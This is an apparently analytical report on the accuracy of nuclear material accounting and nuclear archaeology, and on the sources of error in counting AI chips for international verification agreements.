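A gap above the threshold is good evidence that something is wrong with the balance, but it may be poor evidence of theft. Suppose someone takes 263 kg in a year from one of 100 similar plants. That plant has a 95 per cent chance of an alarm. Nothing is stolen from the other 99, but with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about five of them will have alarms too. An inspector who knows only that a plant has had an alarm should put the chance of theft there at about one in six. The chance is lower if diversion is rarer than one plant in 100, or if leaks and biases also cause alarms.

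The size of the gap gives an inspector almost no information about whether someone has stolen 8 kg. At the example plant, a gap of 40 kg is only about 5 per cent more likely if someone has taken 8 kg than if nobody has taken anything. Even a gap of 200 kg, well above the threshold, is only about 28 per cent more likely, though it strongly suggests a large loss or a serious error in the accounts.

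Evidence of intent has to come from what people did. The IAEA lists ways of concealing a diversion, including falsifying records, tampering with cameras or seals, substituting dummy fuel for real fuel, and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. None of these results from a bad scale. The list also includes obstructing inspectors, which can have an innocent reason. In 2004 Brazil hid large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings, apparently to protect commercial secrets, and later agreed to let inspectors visit.

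How much a gap matters also depends on the state's wider record. In 2011 the IAEA found a discrepancy of 19.8 kg in natural uranium metal and waste from old experiments at an Iranian laboratory. Natural uranium needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb, and the discrepancy was about 0.2 per cent of the agency's significant quantity for the material, which is 10 tonnes. Kuperman and colleagues report that it was still not fully resolved in early 2013. The IAEA had cleared Japan even though 59 kg of plutonium, a far more dangerous material, was still unexplained at Tokai's reprocessing plant, but there it had its own samples to check the official account. In 2012 it said that Iran was not cooperating enough for it to rule out undeclared nuclear activities.

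## Can a historical declaration be checked when the records are poor?

Inspectors can partly check a historical declaration without good records, because making plutonium or enriched uranium leaves physical traces in reactors and waste. Researchers call the study of these traces nuclear archaeology. The best-tested method estimates how much plutonium a reactor made in its lifetime to within a few per cent. For a country that made more than a hundred tonnes, that error is still several tonnes. In South Africa, where inspectors reconstructed a whole weapons programme, old records and the government's cooperation helped more than measurement did in checking the declaration.

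### Testing the documents first

Inspectors normally start with whatever documents exist. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, suggested comparing a reactor's fuel, power and temperature records with those of the mines, fuel factories and separation plants that served it. It is hard to invent a history that is consistent across all these records, though people who knew the plants well could do it. Inspectors can check the age of a paper record from its fibres and ink, but someone could alter a computer file without leaving a trace. A genuine record can also be wrong, as the old waste records at Rocky Flats were.

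In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (2022), Reistad, Glaser and colleagues proposed a framework for using operating records alongside physical samples. They used JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor, as the test case.

### The graphite isotope ratio method

Many plutonium production reactors are large blocks of graphite with channels for uranium fuel. Some of the neutrons released in the fuel turn uranium into plutonium, while others pass into the graphite. Operators replace the fuel often, but the graphite usually stays for the reactor's whole life, so changes in it reflect all the neutrons the reactor ever produced. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, describes how to work back from the graphite to the plutonium:

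1. Analysts choose an impurity. Even purified graphite contains traces of elements such as boron and titanium, and neutrons change the proportions of their isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights). Analysts don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because they know the natural ratio of its isotopes.
2. A machine inside a fuel channel cuts out a piece of graphite about 1 cm across and 2 cm long. Staff record its exact position and clean off any contamination.
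3. A laboratory measures the isotope ratio and calculates the fluence, the total number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre.
4. A computer model of the fuel channel converts this into the plutonium made in the fuel nearby. At one point in BEPO, a British experimental reactor, the answer was about 0.16 grams per centimetre of fuel.
5. Analysts fit a smooth three-dimensional map to the results and add up the plutonium across the core. A large core can have 2,000 channels, each about 6 metres long, or 12 km of fuel in all, so most of the map is an estimate of what lies between the samples.

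Boron gives the simplest version of the third step. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly does, so the ratio of the two falls as the neutron dose rises. If σ is the cross-section, a measure of how likely a boron-10 atom is to absorb a neutron, then:

Fluence = (1/σ) × ln(natural ratio ÷ measured ratio)

If a dose of neutrons halves the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11, ten times that dose leaves only about a thousandth of the original boron-10, which is too little to measure well. Analysts therefore use boron for reactors that ran briefly or at low power, and titanium, whose ratios change more slowly, for reactors that ran for decades. The result would be hard to fake because only neutrons can change the ratios in this way.

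### A blind test in Wales

The main test took place between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a Welsh nuclear power station with graphite reactors. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes how an American team took 90 samples from one reactor and estimated that it had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent, or about 190 kg. The operator withheld its own production figure until the team had made its estimate, which was within 0.3 per cent of that figure, a difference of about 11 kg.

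The match was probably closer than the method normally achieves. If the typical error is 5.2 per cent, an estimate would come this close only about one time in twenty. Either the team was lucky or its stated error was too large, and one test can't show which. The team also knew the reactor's design and fuel history, which an uncooperative state might not provide.

In *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology*, Rademacher and Göttsche (2024) returned to Trawsfynydd with a method that uses several isotope ratios at once. They aimed to recover the reactor's total production and more of its history, such as when it ran and at what power.

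### How many kilograms is a few per cent?

Wood and colleagues calculated that an estimate for a single production reactor would have a standard error of 7 per cent if analysts took about 30 samples and knew little about how the reactor had run. With realistic knowledge of its operation, the error fell to 2.55 per cent. If the errors for different reactors are independent, the percentage error in their combined total is smaller still. Russia made its weapons plutonium in 13 graphite reactors, and an error of 5 per cent in each would give an error of about 1.4 per cent in the total.

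Analysts must also estimate how much plutonium the separation plants failed to recover from the fuel. Wood and colleagues used experience at Hanford to put the uncertainty in this estimate at 1 to 2 per cent of production, and they considered it extremely hard to reduce.

Unofficial estimates of Russia's production of weapon-grade plutonium ranged from 125 to 150 tonnes. The table uses the lower figure:

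| Assumption | Standard error | Tonnes of plutonium | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 independent estimates, each good to 5% | 1.4% | 1.7 | 220 |
| The same, with 1% uncertainty in separation losses | 1.7% | 2.1 | 270 |
| The same, with 2% uncertainty in separation losses | 2.4% | 3.0 | 380 |
| All 13 estimates wrong by the same 5% | 5.0% | 6.3 | 780 |

The last row is an extreme case, but some shared error is likely because the reactors had similar designs and analysts would use the same techniques on all of them. Even so, the method would greatly narrow an uncertainty of tens of tonnes.

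The method would do much less to explain the American gap. Hanford's nine graphite reactors made 67.4 tonnes of plutonium. If the estimate for each reactor had an independent error of 5 per cent, the total would be uncertain by about 1.1 tonnes, almost as much as Hanford's inventory difference. The method therefore could not show whether the missing plutonium had ever existed.

The same percentage uncertainties amount to much less material in a small programme. Göttsche's *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* gives a rough estimate for North Korea, assuming 35 kg of plutonium, uncertain by 10 per cent, and 750 kg of highly enriched uranium, uncertain by 20 per cent. Together these uncertainties equal the material for about seven warheads.

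### Reactors without suitable graphite

Some reactors use heavy water instead of graphite to slow neutrons, as Savannah River's five did. In *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, Gasner and Glaser worked on extending the approach to these reactors, using permanent parts other than graphite. But these reactors can also make tritium, and Fetter pointed out that total neutron exposure does not show how much of each material a reactor made, so a state could understate its plutonium by overstating its tritium.

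Graphite can cause problems too. Russian operators often replaced the graphite linings of their fuel channels, and a new lining has absorbed only part of the reactor's lifetime dose. Leaks of cooling water may have added fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which would make production look too low. Wood and colleagues thought analysts could overcome both problems by choosing their samples carefully.

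### What enrichment waste reveals

Uranium enrichment leaves large amounts of depleted uranium, known as tails, but their weight alone does not show what a plant was making. Fetter calculated that a tonne of tails could come from making 5.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 220 kg of ordinary reactor fuel.

A rarer isotope, uranium-234, helps to distinguish tails left by making reactor fuel from tails left by making weapon-grade uranium. It is lighter than uranium-235, so enrichment removes it from the tails faster, and the longer process needed for weapon-grade uranium removes more of it. Fetter calculated that tails with 0.2 per cent uranium-235 would contain 7.2 parts per million of uranium-234 if the plant had made reactor fuel, but 6.4 if it had made weapon-grade uranium.

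That difference of about 11 per cent is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because the uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent. Inspectors need to know which ore the plant used, or at least that it used the same ore throughout. If the plant made reactor fuel and weapon-grade uranium at the same time, the tails would have an intermediate value that several histories could explain.

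A state could also hide the incriminating tails. Fetter thought this would be difficult on a large scale, and estimated that concealing a tenth of American production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of tails. That seems too high, since his own ratio gives closer to 20,000 tonnes for a tenth of the 1,045 tonnes later declared. Hiding the tails from a single bomb would be easy. Göttsche puts the uranium needed for a moderately sophisticated weapon at 12 to 15 kg, which would leave less than 3 tonnes of tails, while one large American storage tank holds about 14 tonnes of uranium compound.

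Checks on uranium have developed more slowly than those on plutonium. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) described the techniques for highly enriched uranium as promising but still under development. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) proposes looking for radiation damage in PTFE (Teflon) in old enrichment equipment. In experiments, researchers could detect the damage expected from making enough uranium for one weapon. The paper cites an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way in the world's past production of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 5,000 weapons.

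### Reprocessing waste and North Korea

Separating plutonium leaves liquid waste that contains traces of the original fuel. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained 84 grams. According to Göttsche, the isotope plutonium-240 made up 2.4 per cent of the plutonium North Korea showed to inspectors, but about 2.25 per cent of the plutonium in the waste. The figures should have matched if both had come from the same batch of fuel, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of plutonium it had not declared. But the agency could not work out the full history or tell whether the extra plutonium came from one reactor or two.

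Researchers are now trying to recover more of that history from the waste. Using Bayesian inference, they simulate many possible histories, calculate the waste each would leave, and give more weight to those that fit the measurements. In a simplified example, Göttsche showed that several isotopes together could reveal two separate periods of production when a state had declared only one.

*Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) applies this approach to North Korea. Jung reported the first tests against experimental data at a German physics conference in 2026 (summarised in DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, 2026). The method correctly reconstructed how two reactors had operated, one of a British graphite design and the other a common type of power reactor. It would be harder to do this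 for a real waste tank that mixes fuel from many years.

Waste may also be a better guide to what kind of fuel a plant processed than to how much. When American researchers examined by-products from waste processing at Hanford in the 1990s, they found only a weak link with total plutonium production.

### What cleanup destroys

The isotope ratios in a reactor's graphite survive dismantling, but analysts need to know where in the core each sample came from. Once workers have broken up the core and mixed the blocks, total plutonium production is much harder to estimate. Russia planned to keep its old cores intact, which would preserve this evidence. Reprocessing waste can outlast the plant that produced it, but inspectors lose access when a state buries it permanently. They also lose the evidence in enrichment tails when a state uses the depleted uranium for ballast or ammunition.

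A state that wants others to believe its account therefore has a reason to take samples and preserve records before it cleans up. These methods mainly cover production, so inspectors would have to check declared losses to waste and weapons tests separately.

### South Africa's declaration

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September. It then declared the nuclear material it held as of 30 September. IAEA member states asked the agency to verify that this inventory was complete, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors did this.

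The main concern was a pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which had made highly enriched uranium between January 1978 and November 1989. South Africa had already closed it and removed the equipment for the highest stages of enrichment. South Africa offered the plant's operating records, but the inspectors considered them insufficient. It then agreed to provide accounting records, electricity data, details of imports and the records of a second, larger enrichment plant. The safeguards agreement required the country to keep records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s.

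The inspectors compared the uranium-235 entering each plant with the amount in its product and tails, and found an apparent discrepancy at both. The pilot plant had measured its enriched uranium reasonably well, but it had no formal programme for checking measurements of the tails, which its managers considered of little value. The larger plant's measurements were also uncertain. Its managers had been unwilling to stop production and drain the equipment for an accurate inventory, and the inspectors decided not to rely on the yearly MUF figures they received.

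Poor measurement of tails matters because there is so much of them. In 1,000 tonnes of tails, an error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the uranium-235 content amounts to 100 kg of uranium-235. According to Göttsche, the resulting uncertainty in the highly enriched product was 526 kg of uranium-235 at two standard deviations, based on South African calculations. South Africa said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of that, or under about 105 kg.

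The discrepancy was thus well within the expected error, but this was weak reassurance. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so 105 kg is about four significant quantities and 526 kg is about 21.

The inspectors therefore looked for other evidence of how the pilot plant had run. They compared its declared production with its electricity use, the equipment in service, operating settings, and registers of material going in and out. They checked records at random and looked more closely at periods when production had changed. The records agreed with each other and with the declaration, but the electricity data began only in 1980 and so could not confirm the first two years of production. The inspectors also followed the enriched uranium to the plants that turned it into metal and fuel, where the amounts matched, and analysed many samples of enriched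 and depleted uranium.

South Africa let IAEA inspectors visit every place they asked to see, including a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they found no evidence of nuclear testing. But it refused to identify its foreign uranium suppliers and withheld the shipping documents. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete, given the limits of fifteen-year-old data and the quality of the original accounts.

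### The weapons South Africa had not mentioned

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and later destroyed them. The treaty had not required the country to disclose a past weapons programme, and inspectors were already suspicious because it had a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. But the announcement showed that a government could let inspectors into every site they asked to see and still keep a major secret.

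The IAEA added weapons experts to its team, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three of the agency's safeguards officials. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), South Africa invited inspectors to visit all the sites of the former programme. South Africa also gave them records of the uranium parts in its weapons. The inspectors could compare these records with the material accounts to check whether any weapons were missing.

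Later in 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared inventory was consistent with the production history. According to Göttsche, the agency still could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared. Cochran suggested measuring the tails again more accurately. Inspectors later spent several years measuring the various wastes in full, and only then stated that all the highly enriched uranium was accounted for.

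Cooperation gave the inspectors information that no sample could provide, including when the plant had stopped, where its product had gone and how much uranium each weapon had contained. It also let them return with new questions and remeasure the waste. In North Korea, the physical evidence contradicted the declaration much more clearly, but the inspectors did not have enough access to explain the discrepancy.

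Kretzschmar, Ostermann and Rademacher argued in 2026 that uncertainties in nuclear archaeology will probably remain large, and that verification is a social and political process as well as a technical one. For example, the IAEA accepted South Africa's declaration as consistent years before anyone had measured the waste well enough to close the balance.

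## Which causes of error would affect a count of AI chips?

A count of AI chips would avoid most of the problems that made plutonium hard to account for, because chips can be counted one by one, without weighing them or estimating how much material is stuck in pipes. The remaining errors would come mainly from record-keeping and definitions, and some could be much larger than the 2.5 per cent gap in the American plutonium account. For example, Nvidia has at different times described the same rack as holding 144 processors and 72.

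### Which plutonium problems carry over?

The first seven rows of the table are the Department of Energy's explanations for its inventory differences. The last three come from other parts of the nuclear record.

| Cause of error for plutonium | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|
| Holdup in pipes and gloveboxes | None, though staff can forget chips in a storeroom |
| Plutonium mixed with other substances | None |
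| Repeated measurements that disagree | None, if staff read serial numbers |
| No adequate instrument, so staff calculate the amount | Only when someone estimates chips from sales |
| Waste that is hard to measure | Scrapped chips with poor or missing records |
| Unmeasured spills | Unrecorded losses and thefts |
| Mistakes in recording and rounding | Mistyped, duplicated or missing entries |
| Radioactive decay | None, since a broken chip is still there to count |
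| Lost or destroyed early records | Less serious, because most chips are only a few years old |
| Changes of definition | Yes, and probably worse than for plutonium |

Serial numbers also let staff compare two lists instead of two totals, a check that accountants at Aldermaston did not have for plutonium. Suppose a site's records list 1,000 chips, but 20 of them are missing and 20 unlisted chips are present. The inventory difference is zero, but comparing the serial numbers reveals 40 discrepancies.

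This works only if the number staff read belongs to the chip itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still treated a cheap physical identifier for every chip as an open question. Many inventories list whole servers, and if a technician replaces the chips inside one, the server's label will still match the records. People can also move labels on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment alleging that smugglers put genuine serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors.

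Simple mistakes can go uncorrected in widely read tables. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood reproduces Meta's list of what interrupted the training of its Llama 3 language model. Faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) caused 148 of the 419 unplanned interruptions. The list gives this share as 30.1 per cent, but the correct figure is 35.3 per cent.

Calculation errors matter when outsiders estimate a stock they cannot inspect. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue and typical chip prices. It put shipments of Blackwell-generation chips at 2.54 million by October 2025, about 15 per cent below the 3 million implied by a statement from Nvidia's chief executive. An estimate this accurate could reveal that a state had left out half its chips, but it could not reveal that a state had accidentally left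 out 5 per cent.

### What counts as an AI chip?

Any chip can do some AI work, so a baseline needs a cut-off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the cut-off from US export controls, which depends on a chip's performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker sells it for data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs, although Nvidia's best gaming models are not dramatically weaker at AI than its data-centre models. A university with 200 data-centre GPUs and 300 gaming GPUs might report 200 chips or 500, depending on whether it counts the gaming GPUs.

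*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that covers any cluster with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, rather than separating AI chips from other chips. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A laboratory could easily miss the memory limit, and if it checked only speed, it would wrongly leave out any cluster of 10 to 16 H200s.

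Like a forgotten plutonium store, chips left out in this way would not affect the inventory difference.

### One rack, four totals

A modern AI chip can contain more than one die, or piece of silicon. Each Blackwell chip has two dies in one package, the sealed unit that most buyers would call a chip. Nvidia mounts two packages on a module called a superchip and puts 36 superchips in its standard rack. An order for 100 racks could appear in the records as any of these:

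| Unit | Number in 100 racks |
|---|---|
| Racks | 100 |
| Superchips | 3,600 |
| Packages | 7,200 |
| Dies | 14,400 |

Nvidia called this rack the NVL72, after its 72 packages. In 2025 it announced that it would count dies instead from the next generation, Rubin, so a Rubin rack with 72 packages became the NVL144. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, apologised on stage for the change. By 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages and using the name NVL72, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*.

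The confusion between dies and packages has already affected published totals. Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies, so Epoch AI halved the figure. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) says it counts dies, but it lists 72 GPUs for an NVL72 rack, which is the number of packages.

If two companies each own 100 Blackwell racks and one reports packages while the other reports dies, the national total comes to 21,600, which is 50 per cent more than the correct count of 14,400 packages. An error this large is easy to spot once someone compares the total with the number of racks.

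### Chips in transit, in reserve and under repair

Suppose a supplier ships 4,000 chips on 29 June, they arrive on 3 July, and the state counts its chips on 30 June. If the supplier removes them from its books on shipment and the buyer adds them on arrival, nobody counts them. If the supplier waits for proof of delivery and the buyer adds them on payment, both may count them.

Delays of this kind are normal. Epoch AI notes that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. After the servers reach their final owner, installation can take weeks or months. Export records add up past shipments, so they do not show what a site holds today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs, and that checking a chip's location remotely reveals little while it is in a lorry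 or a warehouse.

Spares create a smaller discrepancy. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a site with 63 servers of eight chips each, including three spare servers. A manager who reported only the chips assigned to training would declare 480 instead of 504, which is about 5 per cent too low.

Repairs can make the count too high or too low. If an operator returns 100 faulty chips and the manufacturer sends 100 replacements, the books will be 100 too high until someone deletes the old entries. If the operator deletes those entries before the replacements arrive, and the manufacturer does not list customers' chips in its own stock, the faulty chips will be missing from the national total while they are being repaired.

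### How often do chips fail?

The size of the repair and disposal problem depends on how many chips fail, but most published figures count interruptions to training. Thousands of chips train one model in step, and a fault in one can stop them all. The same chip can often carry on after a restart. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In another study, on 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73 per cent.

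At the site Lablup studied, operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days in 2025, ten of them with an error code from a chip. Nvidia's standard remedy for each of those codes was a restart, a reset or a reboot. Counting all ten failures as dead chips would have given a loss rate of 13 per cent a year.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a much larger Meta job, with about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and faults in the chips' processors or main memory caused 30 per cent of them. With eight chips to a server, these faults caused interruptions at a rate of about three a year for every 100 chips. The number of faulty chips may be lower, because one machine can fail repeatedly. Seven servers in this job caused all 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations.

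People still cite an older estimate that 9 per cent of chips fail each year. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* derived it from the results Meta published in 2024 from its Llama 3 training run. The article counted each of 220 chip and memory faults among 16,384 H100s over 54 days as a failed chip.

Two other sources come closer to measuring repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. Warranty Week (2026) reports that Nvidia's warranty claims rose from 0.17 per cent of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 per cent in the fourth, but this is a share of sales revenue, and the share of chips could differ a good deal.

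| Evidence | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 2026 | Interruptions from chip and memory faults | About 3 per 100 chips a year |
| Lablup, 2025 data | Chip error codes, all with a restart, reset or reboot as the remedy | About 13 per 100 chips a year |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures | 2–5% a month |
| Warranty Week, 2025 data | Nvidia's warranty claims | 0.17–0.90% of sales |
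| Historical: Llama 3, 2024 | Interruptions from chip and memory faults | About 9 per 100 chips a year |

None of these figures is the share of chips that operators throw away each year. That share is probably no more than a few per cent, since restarts and repairs get many of the chips that cause trouble working again.

Operators also retire chips that still work. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years, while the unnamed Google engineer quoted by Tom's Hardware expected one to three. Recent experience suggests that chips stay in use longer. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Google has said it runs eight-year-old chips.

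Retirements are also few because the stock is growing fast. If purchases double every year and every chip lasts exactly three years, about 7 per cent of the stock is retired each year. If every chip lasts six years, the figure is less than 1 per cent. Poor disposal records would therefore do limited harm to an early baseline, but would matter more once growth slows.

### Scrap and resale

Scrapped chips are the nearest equivalent of the plutonium that Rocky Flats buried in Idaho. Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and threw away 400 without recording it. A careful count would correctly find 9,600, but the manufacturer's sales records would show 10,000. Inspectors would find 400 chips missing and have no way to check what happened to them.

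Scher and colleagues propose that states treat broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. This avoids arguments about whether a chip is beyond repair, but a site with 9,600 working chips and 150 broken ones must then declare 9,750. If it declared only the working chips, its count would be 150 short even though it had hidden nothing. The rule also cannot provide certificates for chips scrapped before the agreement began.

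Resale spreads chips among owners who are harder to find. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors supplying a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. If a company sells 500 used chips but forgets to update its register, and the buyer also reports them, the inventory counts them twice. If neither reports them, the inventory omits them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. A government could honestly leave these chips out of its count because their owners had hidden them.

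### Owners, hosts and tenants

One company may own a group of chips, another may run the building they are in, and a third may rent them to train models. An inventory would count 20,000 chips as 60,000 if all three companies reported them, and would omit them if each company assumed that another would report them.

Researchers who count chips choose one of the three. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, not to the AI developer that uses them, and notes that some chips have joint owners. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate estimate of the chips developers use. Adding the two estimates together would count many chips twice, even if both are right.

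The draft treaty has a gap of this kind. It treats three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as one covered cluster, because together they exceed the limit of 16, and it expects organisations to report clusters above the limit to their government. If three firms each rent space for one of those servers, each has only eight chips and may think it has nothing to report. Making the building's operator responsible for reporting would solve this.

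Chips can also be in a different country from the company that owns them. Epoch AI's figure for China covers chips sold to companies based there, but some of those chips may be in other countries. If an American company keeps 50,000 chips in Norway, both countries might declare them, or neither might. A baseline that counts chips by territory would assign them to Norway.

### Count dates and secret sites

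The date of a count matters, even to within a few days, because the stock of AI chips is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about 22,000 a day, so two counts of the world's TPUs taken two weeks apart would differ by about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Counting a country's sites on different dates can cause inspectors to count some chips twice and miss others. Suppose they count one site on 1 March and another on 20 March. If the owner moves 1,000 chips from the first site to the second on 10 March, inspectors count those chips twice. If the owner moves them the other way, inspectors miss them. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to submit their registers but sets no common date for the counts.

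A count may also omit chips at secret sites, because the officials who compile it may not know what an intelligence agency owns. Similarly, the American report of 1978 left out the plutonium at Rocky Flats because the figures were classified. If a ministry declares 1 million chips and has no access to the records for another 20,000, its total will be about 2 per cent too low, even though its own accounts balance. If it says that it has excluded secret sites, the declaration is incomplete but not wrong. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI and that future treaties might have to cover those uses too. Under such a treaty, stating the exclusion would not be enough.

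### Converting a correct count into H100-equivalents

Even a perfect count of chips can give very different totals of computing capacity, depending on the number format used to measure it. AI chips can store each number in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and they work faster but less precisely with fewer bits. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Newer chips speed up more when they use fewer bits. Nvidia's figures for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs imply that each chip performs 4,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A Rubin is therefore worth about 4 H100s when capacity is measured at 16 bits and 8.8 when it is measured at 8 bits.

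Here is the effect on an invented national stock:

| | Chips | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rubin | 40,000 | 162,000 | 354,000 |
| **Total** | **140,000** | **262,000** | **454,000** |

The choice of format alone raises the total by 73 per cent. It also changes how much a counting error affects the total. By the 8-bit measure, overlooking 1,000 H100s lowers the total by 0.2 per cent, while overlooking 1,000 Rubins lowers it by 1.9 per cent.

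Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) converted chips by 16-bit speed. Epoch AI now uses 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit. Comparing its older and newer totals directly would therefore mix the change in method with real growth.

Scher and colleagues define the unit in two ways, as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or as a score calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits. The two definitions agree for an H100. A Rubin counts as 4 units under the first definition, but as 8.8 under the second if the state calculates the score from 8-bit speed. Scher and colleagues do not specify which format to use.

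Measuring chips by speed also ignores memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 despite holding much more data. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares how well chips run trained AI models, accounting for memory and communication between chips. The safest course is to declare the number of each chip model, as the draft treaty requires, because anyone can then redo the conversion when the preferred measure changes.

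### What verification researchers say

Most proposed chip registers would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to nuclear material accountancy, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a registry that would require owners to report possession, transfer and decommissioning. Such a system would prevent many resale and disposal errors for new chips. It would help less with a baseline count, which has to start with chips that are already scattered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that millions of these chips exist and that its authors know of no central tracking.

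Aarne and Petrie propose a "census" based on manufacturers' records and any government registers. They expect it to find nearly all data-centre chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own most of them, but they do not expect perfect coverage. Near-complete coverage is plausible for the total, but the errors would be concentrated among small owners, resellers and secret sites.

It is less clear how much those errors matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the use of thousands of chips for months at a time, and a few mislaid servers would make little difference at that scale. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers could train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Small sites would then need checking too, because many small omissions could together be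 dangerous.

Most of this work is about catching states that hide chips, and much less of it deals with honest mistakes. Scher and colleagues want assurance that authorities have not accidentally overlooked any clusters, but their article on registers sets no margin of error. Aarne and Petrie give no figure for the coverage they expect from a census. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips, but its sampling plan does not include an estimate of how many an honest site might fail to produce. An inspector who found all but three of 1,000 sampled chips would need another source to judge whether the shortfall was ordinary carelessness.

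## How accurately do organisations count equipment with serial numbers?

Audits of other government equipment give a rough idea of how much error to expect from ordinary carelessness in a count of chips. They suggest errors of about 1 to 5 per cent of items where the holder keeps good records, and far larger ones when many offices apply a new definition for the first time. The evidence is thin, partly because some holders cannot tell the auditors their total holdings. The closest case involving AI chips is that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, but it is under criminal investigation and so cannot serve as an example of honest error.

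### How 2,094 data centres became 10,584

In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, began a programme to close surplus federal data centres. It asked 24 departments and agencies to list what they had, much as an agreement on AI chips would ask states for a baseline. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, followed the count for years. GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2016) gives these totals:

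| Date | Data centres | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 2,094 | – | Larger rooms only |
| December 2011 | 3,133 | 1,039 | OMB's estimate for rooms of any size |
| July 2013 | 6,836 | 3,703 | Lists from 22 of the 24 agencies |
| May 2014 | 9,658 | 2,822 | Agencies' updated lists |
| November 2015 | 10,584 | 926 | Agencies' updated lists |

At first OMB counted only rooms larger than 500 square feet (about 46 square metres) that met strict standards for staying in operation. In October 2011 it began counting rooms of any size, and in March 2012 it clarified that even a closet could qualify. The government's chief information officer attributed the growth mainly to this wider definition and to better reporting by the agencies, but did not say how much each contributed.

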